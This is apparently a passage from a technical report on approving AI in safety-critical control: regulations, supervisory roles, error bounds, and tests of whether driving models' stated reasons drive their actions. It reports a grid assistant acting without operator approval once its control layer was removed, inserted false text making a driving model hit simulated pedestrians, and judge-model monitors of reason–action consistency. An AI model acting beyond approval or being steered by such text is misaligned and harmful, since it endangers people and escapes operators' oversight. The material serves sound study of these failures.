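The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They ask developers to consider how severe the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. Both are low for a tool that sorts maintenance reports for an engineer and high for one that moves control rods. The principles add no legal requirements, so an applicant still has to persuade the national regulator under its existing safety rules. An explanation of the model is one form of supporting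 evidence.

### European Union law

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act imposes duties on the suppliers and users of high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. A model described as an "optimiser" is still a safety component if a wrong set point could hurt someone.

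Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe what the system can provide to help explain that output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to override or stop it.

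Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 of the Act requires an explanation of the model's internal computation. A supplier could argue that a proposed water pressure is interpretable enough if it comes with a known error range and a list of the readings it was based on. That argument is weaker if the overseer cannot tell whether the model has allowed for a pump under repair. Good test results are not enough, because the supplier must meet both articles as well as the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and record-keeping.

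Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but excludes the critical infrastructure category. A household that loses its water supply because of a model's decision therefore has no right under that article to learn why. The Act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly.

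The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for AI in critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Amendments can change the list of products as well as the dates, so an approver should check both in the consolidated law in force on the day of the decision.

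The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, contains the clearest requirement that a machine give reasons for its actions. Where relevant, machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour must communicate its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why) to operators in a comprehensible way. For example, a robot arm might announce that it will move left because a person has entered the cell on its right. The regulation does not specify how a manufacturer should prove that the stated reason is the real one. Lawyers can also dispute whether a model that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

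Other provisions of the regulation do not depend on understanding the model. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year in case an authority asks for proof of conformity. An independent body must also assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning.

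### The requirements compared

"Other evidence" in the last column means evidence that an approver can accept when nobody can explain the model's individual decisions.

| Text | Status | Explanation, and for whom | Can other evidence stand in? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OT guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary, December 2025 | Encouraged where possible, for operators and auditors | Yes for general use, through logs, tests and human control. The agencies advise against LLMs for safety decisions in any case |
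| TR 5469 | Informative, January 2024 | Documented evaluation, for developers, assessors and others | Yes for Class II. No known route for Class III above Level D |
| IEC 61508, third edition, with TS 22440 | In development, new edition expected early 2027 | Not settled until TS 22440 is final | Class II needs the methods in TS 22440 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, December 2024 | Supporting evidence, for safety assessors | Yes, within the assurance argument |
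| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it, since 2021 | System documents for the approval authority, no reason for each manoeuvre | Yes, through audit, tests and event records |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, March 2024 | Yes, for developers, authorities, investigators and users | Partly, through added risk mitigation |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, July 2024 | No separate duty | Existing aviation rules decide |
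| Nuclear regulators' principles | Non-binding, September 2024 | Supporting evidence, for the national regulator | Existing nuclear rules decide |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding law; 2024 start dates subject to a proposed delay | Interpretable output, for deployers and overseers | No, other duties apply in addition |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Planned actions and reasons where relevant, for operators | No, records and movement limits apply in addition |

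## Choosing what the model may decide

The same language model could write a boiler's program, recommend a water temperature to an operator, send that temperature to the controller, or move the gas valve directly. Each role needs a different kind of explanation, so a designer should decide on the role before choosing a model or an explanation method. Du and Chan found that guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the fast control loop.

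| Role | What someone must explain | To whom | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing control code offline | How the finished program behaves | The engineer who approves it | Days or weeks |
| Advising an operator | Which data and calculations support the advice, and what it leaves out | The operator | Usually minutes |
| Supervising a conventional controller | How far wrong a target can be, and why it changed | The approver, then the operator on shift | Before approval, then minutes to hours |
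| Directly producing movements | How the model behaves across many situations, and what caused a particular movement | The approver, then investigators | Before approval and after an incident, with almost none during the movement |

### Writing control code offline

A model that only writes code finishes its work before the plant starts. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) describes an experiment by Ren and colleagues in which six language model agents wrote a building's controller. The agents split the work of interpreting data, designing a predictive model, and writing, running and correcting the code. They succeeded in 93.3 percent of repeated runs, compared with 66.7 percent for a single agent. The selected controller reduced energy costs and discomfort compared with the baseline.

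The agents produced a conventional model predictive control (MPC) program, which repeatedly predicts how the building will respond and chooses commands accordingly. Only this controller runs the building, so the approving engineer has to understand the finished program but not why the agents wrote it that way. A failed run wastes some computing time and endangers nobody. A program that runs well but contains a hidden mistake is a more serious risk, and engineers can test or formally verify the code before installing it.

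The drawback is that the model isn't involved when something unexpected happens. If an operator reports at noon that a window is broken, the MPC program can use that information only if somebody designed an input for it.

### Advising an operator

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested an assistant for the control room of a power grid. It worked on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a simulation that uses measurements from the real network. The language model chooses an analysis from an approved list and fills in the details. Conventional software does the calculation, and a separate control layer inserts the resulting numbers into the answer.

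In 590 runs, the main model chose the right tool 96.5 percent of the time and completed 93.7 percent of the tasks, failing about 37. The control layer enforced four rules: run only approved tools, stop after a set number of steps, get the operator's approval before any action with side effects, and show only numbers that the conventional software computed. All four rules held in 1,416 runs with four language models, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 0.2 percent.

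When the researchers then removed the layer, the same model carried out the action without permission in all 45 runs that required approval, and the conventional software supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of the model's answers. A model therefore remains an adviser only as long as the surrounding software keeps it in that role. An instruction in the prompt to wait for approval doesn't offer the same protection.

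The operator needs enough explanation to accept or reject the advice in the time available. In this system every number comes with its unit, variable and time, so an operator can notice when an answer refers to yesterday's load. The operator will find it harder to notice that the model simulated the failure of the wrong power line, because all the numbers on the screen may be correct.

For some advice, a calculation can partly replace an explanation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which its developers tested on 39 simulated grid failures. After the agent proposes each repair, software calculates the voltages and line loads. In one example, the agent disconnects a line, the calculation shows excessive voltage at two points, and the agent responds by lowering generator set points. An operator can repeat the calculation without knowing how the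 model found the repair. The calculation shows whether the repair keeps the simulated grid within limits, but not whether a less disruptive repair exists.

An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

### Supervising a conventional controller

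Letting a model choose heating targets is relatively low-risk, because rooms warm slowly and a mistake usually causes discomfort rather than injury. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to choose set points for seven heating and cooling units in an occupied office in Yokohama. Every two hours the model received sensor readings, estimates of power use and comfort ratings from the office workers. The researchers took the most frequent of ten answers, and human operators checked the settings.

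When the language model chose the temperature targets, the office used 47.92 percent less electricity than under its normal control, and comfort scores improved by about 26 percent. But the normal control kept the target at 23 °C. On the days the researchers describe in detail, the model often chose 19 or 20 °C or turned units off. A simple timetable with lower settings might have saved much of that energy.

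The researchers wanted ten answers because GPT-4 answered inconsistently in a preliminary test. They asked it how much to cool four rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C, with a target of 22 °C. It gave the 19 °C room more cooling than the 23 °C room, and it kept the four values in a consistent order in only about 30 percent of trials. Taking the most frequent answer reduces random variation, but it doesn't help when most of the ten answers share the same mistake.

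One such mistake came from missing information. Without a map of where people were sitting, the model could turn off the heating in an occupied area because nobody there had sent a rating. An operator would have up to two hours to catch this, and could do so by checking the list of inputs, without knowing anything about the model's internal computation.

There is little other evidence from real buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) covers fifteen studies of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control and finds such evidence mainly in two papers from the Yokohama project. Nearly all the others describe methods that nobody has tried in service.

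Tests on two simulated process plants show more clearly which tasks suit a supervising model. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set purity targets every five minutes for a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. When the column had to reach new targets under unusual conditions, the model's accumulated error was at most 36 percent of that of conventional model predictive control (MPC). When the column had to be held steady against disturbances, the model's error was about ten times larger than MPC's. Rosenthal therefore recommends MPC for routine regulation and the language model only where the plant needs a new plan.

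Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The models supervised a simulated chemical plant whose reactor is unstable without control. They could change nine set points, switch on prepared control loops, start one of four approved procedures or shut the plant down, but they could not move a valve directly. In 39 episodes per configuration, the models stabilised almost every disturbance that would have shut the plant down under basic control.

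Full conventional control also kept the plant running in the five scenarios that Alhazmi designed to test safety. The result is therefore most relevant to plants whose advanced control loops are out of service, which he says is common. The models' weaknesses included sometimes intervening in disturbances that would have corrected themselves and sometimes abandoning a diagnosis. They gave one diagnosis from a list of twelve with each action, so an operator could compare the diagnosis with the alarms.

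### How much harm a wrong target can do

Approving a supervising model requires knowing how wrong its targets can be and how the controller will respond to them. Du and Chan describe this with three formulas. The first is *θ* = *θ\** + *δ*, where *θ* (theta) is the setting the model sends, such as a target temperature, *θ\** is the ideal setting at that moment, and *δ* (delta) is the model's error.

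The second formula limits how often large errors occur: P(‖*δ*‖ > *ε*) ≤ *β*(*ε*). P stands for probability, and the double bars mean the size of the error regardless of its direction. The designer picks an error size *ε* (epsilon), and the probability of a larger error is at most *β*(*ε*) (beta). If *β*(5) is 0.001 for a heating system, the chance that a target is more than 5 degrees wrong is at most 1 in 1,000.

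The third formula, ‖Δ*κ*‖ ≤ *L*‖*δ*‖, limits how much the model's error can change the command sent to the equipment. The controller's rule for turning measurements and settings into a command is *κ* (kappa), and Δ*κ* is the change in the command caused by the error. *L* is the most the command can change per unit of change in the setting.

For example, suppose a heater's power in kilowatts is 2 × (target − room temperature), so *L* is 2. If the room is at 18 °C and the ideal target is 20 °C, the power is 4 kW. If the model sends 25 °C instead, *δ* is 5 degrees and the power rises to 14 kW. The increase of 10 kW is exactly *L* times the error.

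The room eventually stops warming. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and the room loses 0.5 kW for every degree it is warmer than outside. With the ideal target, the room stays at 18 °C, because a controller this simple settles somewhat below its target. With the wrong target, it warms to 22 °C, where heating and heat loss balance again. Control engineers call a system input-to-state stable when a limited disturbance causes only a limited deviation.

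Adding a component that clamps every target to between 18 and 22 °C would change the model's 25 °C to 22 °C, reducing the error to 2 degrees. The heater's power would then rise from 4 to 8 kW, and the room would settle at 19.6 °C. As long as the ideal target is within that range, the error after clamping cannot exceed 4 degrees, or 8 kW at the heater. This holds even if the model outputs 500 °C, and we can establish it without explaining the model. In Yokohama, the range of 18 to 26 °C was in the prompt, which can discourage extreme answers but cannot block them, so the human check had to block them.

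Du and Chan call their stability argument "a design template, not a theorem". It requires a controller that is already stable and a known limit on the model's error, and *β* is an assumption. They acknowledge nobody can yet bound the error reliably. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its token probabilities don't show how often it makes mistakes.

For a conventional supervisor, an engineer may be able to derive the largest possible error from the program. A language model is too opaque for that, so the engineer has to estimate *β* by testing. If 3,000 test cases that resemble the inputs in service produce no error above 5 degrees, the 95 percent upper limit on *β*(5) is 0.001. A model that sets a target every two hours makes twelve decisions a day, so this result can't rule out an average of one such error about every 83 days.

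Measuring the error is difficult because the tester must know the ideal setting for each case. Office workers may disagree about the ideal temperature, and finding the ideal pressure for a chemical plant may require a detailed simulation.

Clamping reduces the dependence on *β*, but only if every setting in the band is safe. A tank level of 80 percent may be safe on a dry day but cause an overflow in a storm. The formula with *L* also assumes that a small change in a setting causes only a small change in the controller's command. If the model chooses between heating and cooling, one wrong word reverses the command. Du and Chan note that the stability of systems in which a language model switches modes remains largely unanalysed.

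### Delay and failed calls

Engineers can measure the model's delays and count its failed calls without explaining its outputs. Du and Chan treat a slow answer as a delayed signal and a failed call as a lost network message, two problems that control engineers already know how to analyse. The controller keeps the last setting between answers and after a failed call.

Keeping the last setting is harmless if it holds an office at 20 °C, but not if it makes a tank fill faster. A designer should therefore give each setting an expiry time, after which the controller returns to a fixed safe value.

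If the connection to the model fails, Rosenthal's software stops the control loop and logs that cycle as failed. If an answer arrives but fails the basic checks, the model has two chances to revise it. If both revisions fail, the software repeats the last accepted target, or ends the run if it hasn't accepted one yet. Ending a run is fine in a simulation, but a working plant needs another controller ready to take over.

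Delay also limits how many attempts a model gets. In Alhazmi's plant, an action takes effect three minutes after the model is called, and at least 15 minutes pass between decisions. Suppose that when the model is called, the reactor pressure is 100 kPa below its shutdown limit and rising by 10 kPa a minute. By the time the first action takes effect, the pressure is 70 kPa below the limit. If the action doesn't slow the rise, the plant shuts down ten minutes after the call, before the model can make a second decision.

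### The cost of a narrow role, and direct control

Restrictions that prevent bad decisions can also prevent good ones. The clamp that stops the 25 °C target would also block 12 °C for an empty building, which could be the right choice. Alhazmi's models cannot correct a fault if the only remedy is an unusual valve position.

Uddin and Salam (2025), in *Beyond Rule-Based Context Awareness*, argue for giving language models a broader role. They point out that people have to update rule-based systems by hand, that rules multiply and conflict as conditions are added, and that noisy or missing readings can lead to wrong decisions. A language model could interpret a situation that nobody wrote a rule for. However, their position paper presents no experiment. It also claims that language models can offer explanations that people find natural, but such explanations would be plausible and may not reflect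 how the model reached its decision.

SayCan and RT-2 show the difference between giving a language model a narrow role in a robot and giving it direct control. In SayCan, as Du and Chan describe it, a language model proposes skills and a second learned component allows only those the robot can perform in its surroundings. RT-2 is a vision-language-action model and outputs the robot's actions itself. Du and Chan find essentially no formal guarantees for it.

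Developers of driving VLAs accept this loss partly because hand-made interfaces discard information. In a traditional design, one program detects objects and passes a list of them to another that plans the route. If the list has no entry for a police officer's hand signal, the planner never receives it. A VLA can learn the whole process of turning camera images into a trajectory, so engineers don't have to decide in advance which information matters.

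*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving VLA from the chip maker NVIDIA, writes a reason and plans about six seconds of movement. In tests on city roads, it responded in 99 milliseconds. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that produced only trajectories, and in simulation it left the road 35 percent less often. Because both versions plan the car's movements directly, the comparison supports adding written reasoning but does not show that direct control is better than giving the model a narrower role.

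Carmakers already sell this kind of control. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer XPeng began fully releasing its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026. According to company figures in 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026), drivers of cars with the smaller "Lite" version then took over 28 percent less often per 100 kilometres on small roads, and the share of city distance they drove with the system rose by 30 percent. Takeovers may have fallen because the system drives better or because drivers have become less watchful, and neither figure measures accidents.

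XPeng trained the Lite version to imitate a larger model. The Lite version has its own parameters, so an explanation of the larger model may not apply to it. XPeng also planned to start shipping customers a version for a different chip in December 2026. The approver needs evidence for the exact version in the car.

If a model explains a movement during the drive, nobody has time to read the explanation and judge the movement before the car makes it. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds, and 28 metres in the two seconds a driver takes to read a sentence. The people who approve the model must therefore examine its behaviour before release, and investigators need records that help them find the cause of a crash.

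Du and Chan base the supervisory role on what engineers can currently prove, and don't see it as a permanent limit. Before a model moves into the fast loop, they want it to be fast enough, to be either verified or surrounded by a certified safety filter, and to have a bound on its error. *Alpamayo-R1*'s response time is encouraging, but the error bound is still missing. A fixed clamp is also less useful for steering than in the heating example, because a steering angle that is safe on an empty road may be fatal beside a cyclist.

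## Testing whether the model's stated reasons drive its actions

In 2026, several groups tested driving VLAs that write a reason, such as "stop for the pedestrian in the lane", before they output a trajectory. The groups changed the written reason or the scene and measured whether the trajectory changed too. Their results differ between models and, for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, between studies.

### Earlier tests on question answering

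Researchers first used such tests on models that answer questions in text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, trace the method to two studies from 2023. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or put mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. Turpin and colleagues instead put biasing cues into the questions. One example of such a cue is a set of sample questions whose right answer is always A. The cues shifted answers by up to 36 percent without appearing in the models' written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues also altered the input to check whether the explanations of newer reasoning models reflected the change.

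Editing a model's stated reasons either changes its answer to a quiz question or doesn't, but a trajectory is a list of positions, and almost any edit moves it slightly. A test of a driving model therefore needs controls that show how much movement is meaningful.

### The test procedure

Manalu and colleagues use an especially full set of controls. For one scene, the test runs as follows:

1. Let the model write its reasoning and plan a trajectory as usual. Then put the same text back in through the editing software and plan again with the same random seed. The trajectory should stay the same. If it moves, the software itself is disturbing the model.
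2. Paraphrase the text without changing its meaning. Any movement now comes from the wording alone.
3. Reverse the decision in the text. For example, a nudge to the left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge to the right around a truck on the left.
4. Delete the text, or replace it with meaningless filler of the same length. This shows whether the model needs text at all.
5. Remove the object that the original text cited from the camera images, and let the model write new reasoning and plan a new trajectory.
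6. Blank the cameras, and record how far the trajectory moves without any view of the road.

The tester compares each new trajectory with the one the model planned from its own text. Average displacement is the mean distance between matching points on the two paths, and endpoint displacement is the distance between their last points. If two paths are 0.5, 1 and 3 metres apart at three successive points, the average displacement is 1.5 metres and the endpoint displacement is 3 metres.

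Manalu and colleagues then subtract the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = *d*(edited text) − *d*(paraphrase)

Here *d* is the displacement and Δ is the part of it due to the change in meaning. Suppose reversing the decision moves the path by 0.8 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 metres. Then Δ is 0.6 metres, or 20 percent of the blanking effect. This percentage depends on how much the model uses its cameras as well as its text, so it is best to report Δ in metres too.

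When Nguyen and colleagues re-inserted a model's own text, the trajectory stayed the same, apart from differences of under 2 millimetres in one model, which they attributed to rounding. The trajectory would also stay the same if the inserted text never reached the part of the model that plans the movement. A tester who finds that no edit has any effect should confirm that the planning part received the new text.

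The procedure also suits a model that writes a reason for a set point. The tester could change "the tank is nearly full" to "the tank is nearly empty" in the model's reasoning, leave the sensor readings unchanged, and check whether the model proposes a higher inflow. Withholding the readings would replace the step of blanking the cameras.

### What happens when testers change the text

Nguyen and colleagues tested three models in CARLA, a driving simulator. One of them, ORION, describes the scene, lists the important objects and recommends an action before it plans. When the road was empty, the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, which should have slowed the car. Instead, its average speed rose from 6.45 metres per second with ORION's own text to over 8 with the inserted text.

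ORION's text affects the car, but not through its meaning. The researchers took a text that ORION had written while braking, which recommended keeping the same speed, and inserted it at every step. This shortened the distance planned for the next three seconds in 81.9 percent of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words at random barely changed the result, with a shorter distance in 81.4 percent of steps and an average reduction of 0.429 metres. Replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, nearly doubled the average reduction to 0.846 metres.

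Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, changed its plans according to what a sentence said. On an empty road, a sentence about a stationary car in the lane shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. A sentence about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These changes accumulated as the simulated car carried out successive altered plans, and after 5.9 seconds the car with the false report of a stationary vehicle was 20.1 metres behind.

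On a second route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while writing about speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route all four times.

They then placed obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting the false statement that the road was clear. The model stopped every time with its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in 4 of 4 runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in 3 of 4, but it still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the model's visual input when an obstacle is inconspicuous, but not when it dominates the view. The crashes prove that a false sentence can cause a crash, but four runs are too few to estimate how often, since a true crash rate of 47 percent would produce four crashes in four runs about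 one time in twenty.

Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real driving, with 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, which has the camera format that the Alpamayo models require. Besides rewriting the decision, they tried negating it with a fixed template and replacing it with one from another scene. The table gives the average displacement, minus the paraphrase effect, as a percentage of the blanking effect, calculated from the published displacements.

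| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

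AutoVLA and ORION depend more on having some text than on what it means. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, which fits the result with shuffled words. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its text moved the path hardly more than a paraphrase did. Its own text therefore seems to add little to what it gets from the images, even though a contrary sentence can change the car's path.

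The largest effect of a changed meaning was 19.46 percent of the blanking effect. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, and it is weak compared with losing sight of the road. But the same edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.09 metres, about the width of a car, which is enough to matter beside a cyclist. The forward distances that Nguyen and colleagues measured also show that Alpamayo 1.5's path changed in the direction the new text called for, which displacement alone can't show.

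### What happens when testers change the scene

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the object a model cites affects its actions by erasing 425 such objects from the images given to AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. Their software also removed shadows and reflections, because the red glare of a tail light can reveal an erased car. They discarded scenes where such traces remained.

In every scene Manalu and colleagues evaluated, the new text no longer cited the missing object, so the models' descriptions follow the images. However, the trajectories did not always match the descriptions. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurs.

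Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, disturbed the scene less selectively. They blurred the front camera images given to Alpamayo-R1 and covered a tenth of each. Both the text and the trajectory changed in 83.4 percent of 265 valid runs, and only the trajectory changed in 14.3 percent. They call the latter silent failures, because someone watching only the text would not notice the change.

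A run counts as faithful when both the text and the path change, which is generous because blur can alter each separately. Chance may also account for some of the changes, since the model gave different explanations for 88 of 100 clips when only the random seed differed.

### Comparing the words with the movement

An easier test compares what the model writes with what it plans, without changing anything. ORION did well on this test in the simulator. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold speed matched its movement in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in only 13 percent of cases when it was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane. Part of that mismatch arises because the model slows early and keeps writing that it should slow down when it is already crawling.

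The interventions indicate that Alpamayo 1.5's words themselves affect its movements, whereas ORION's words and movements agree because both respond to the same images. An approver who looked only at the figures on agreement between words and movements would wrongly choose ORION as the model with the more honest explanations.

Manalu and colleagues found the same reversal with left and right. AutoVLA, which barely reacts to most changes of meaning, ended up on the side it had named in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

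Those low figures may be partly an artefact of the measure. Manalu and colleagues judged direction from the sideways position of the path's endpoint, which can mislead when the road bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a scene in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin. The road bent to the right, and the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of a straight line drawn from the front of the car. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved left as the model had written, from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left. Bends could therefore explain some of Alpamayo 1.5's 84 contradictions, but finding out how many would require lane maps.

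Mayumu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1 carried out every nudge it announced. Their paper gives numerical rules for recognising a stop, a slowdown and a turn, but none for a nudge, so this result is hard to compare with the 59 of 121. They found far more mismatches in speed. In 37.9 percent of the cases where the model wrote that it would stop, the planned path did not end in a stop. Some of those plans may have been harmless, since a car that begins braking for a distant light may still be moving when its six-second plan ends.

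### Why the studies of Alpamayo disagree

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative result for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five trajectories stayed close together, even after the researchers hid the camera images and the record of the car's recent motion. They conclude that the part of the model that plans the trajectory never uses the reasoning.

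One scene cannot support such a general conclusion, and the responses that Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues measured in the same model contradict it. The rest of *CausalDriveBench* consists of 7,285 questions about what causes a car's behaviour. Across 13 models, the score on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path (*r* = −0.1). A model can therefore explain traffic well and drive badly, or the reverse, but this result does not show whether a particular sentence affects a particular movement.

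Unfamiliar images explain part of the disagreement. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real recordings, while the CARLA simulator produces computer graphics. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model extracts less information from the simulated images and so relies more on text, and they treat their effect sizes as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used images similar to the training data, which give the model more usable visual information alongside the text.

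Unfamiliar images cannot explain the result of Chembu and colleagues, whose scene came from yet another dataset, nuScenes. If poor vision strengthens the influence of text, hiding the cameras should have strengthened it further. The inserted text may not have reached the planning part, or its effect may have been too small to see. The researchers judged the spread by eye from plotted curves, where a shift of a few tenths of a metre is easy to miss.

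Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Nguyen and colleagues describe the coupling between stated reasons and actions in Alpamayo 1.5 as strong, based on shifts of about 0.4 metres in a two-second plan. Manalu and colleagues call it weak after finding an average shift of 0.64 metres along the whole path. The two groups disagree more about how to describe the effect than about its size. The effect of such a shift on a moving car depends on whether later plans correct it or add to it, which only a test in which the car acts on its plans can show. The most relevant test for an approval would use the vehicle's own cameras and report metres travelled.

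It is also unclear whether the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for good outputs. In the simulator, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened R1's planned distance by 0.04 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's by 0.35 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. Their team and Manalu's both treat the R1 weights they tested as lacking this stage. But *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's paper on the model, describes reinforcement learning as part of R1's training and credits it with a 37 percent improvement in the consistency of reasoning and action.

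Both accounts can be true if NVIDIA released weights from an earlier stage of training. Until the company confirms which stage the public file contains, readers can't assume the 37 percent applies to it. In any case, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger base model and more training data among the changes in version 1.5.

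### The coupling dilemma

The model's stated reasons cannot explain its trajectory if they have little influence on it, but if they influence it strongly, a mistake in them can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, and they find that neither ORION nor Alpamayo 1.5 avoids it.

The researchers supplied the false sentence in the crash runs, but in service the model could produce one itself. Yu and colleagues checked 150 statements by Alpamayo 1.5 and found that 43 relied on something the scene did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was really in the next lane. Omissions are also a risk. In 94 of 282 runs, Alpamayo-R1 did not mention a pedestrian whom Mayumu and colleagues counted as relevant. However, they counted anyone within 30 metres along the road and 15 metres to the side, which includes people walking safely on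 the pavement.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they affect the trajectory, or limiting how much the text can change a safety-critical decision. For example, a designer might let the text slow the car but never let it cancel braking triggered by the images. Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, so this restriction reduces the risk without removing it. A safety filter that checks the trajectory against sensor data would similarly limit the damage.

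How tightly the model's text should be coupled to the car's actions depends on how the safety case uses the text. If nobody relies on the text to approve, supervise or investigate the car, loose coupling does little harm and removes one way of causing a crash, but the supplier should then not present the text as the reason for the car's actions. If the safety case relies on people correcting the car through its text, the coupling has to be tight, and errors in the text have to be analysed as a hazard, just as sensor faults are.

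### Monitoring consistency during the drive

A monitor can make some use of the model's stated reasons without determining whether they are faithful. If the model writes that it will stop and then plans to drive on, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 pairs of statements and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, collected in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives.

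A person first judged each statement without seeing the trajectory. To count as reliable, a statement had to fit the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a reason that supported the manoeuvre. A third of the statements failed. The model did best on routine lane keeping, where 61 of 75 statements were reliable, and much worse on lane changes, where 16 of 42 were.

That left 100 reliable statements. In 26 cases the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre, and 7 of those trajectories (27 percent) were unsafe. Of the 74 that did, 2 (3 percent) were unsafe. If consistency were unrelated to safety, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 1,000 times.

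The automatic monitor gives the statement and the trajectory to a second model, the judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and only the planned positions as evidence, the monitor caught 18 of the 26 inconsistent pairs and wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 consistent ones. When the researchers added the car's position relative to its lane, the monitor caught 21 and wrongly flagged 4. Most of the improvement came from the judge no longer mistaking bends in the road for lane changes.

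The same monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so only 7 of its 25 alarms pointed to a real hazard. Two simpler monitors that did not use the text caught at most 4 of the 9. A false alarm does little harm if the plan is saved for later review, but much more if the car brakes.

Speed is another constraint, since the driving model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took 3.75 seconds per verdict, long enough for about 38 plans. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing an answer, took 0.102 seconds, but it flagged 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. With a small open model as judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 percent but reduced the share of inconsistencies caught from 88 to 60 percent.

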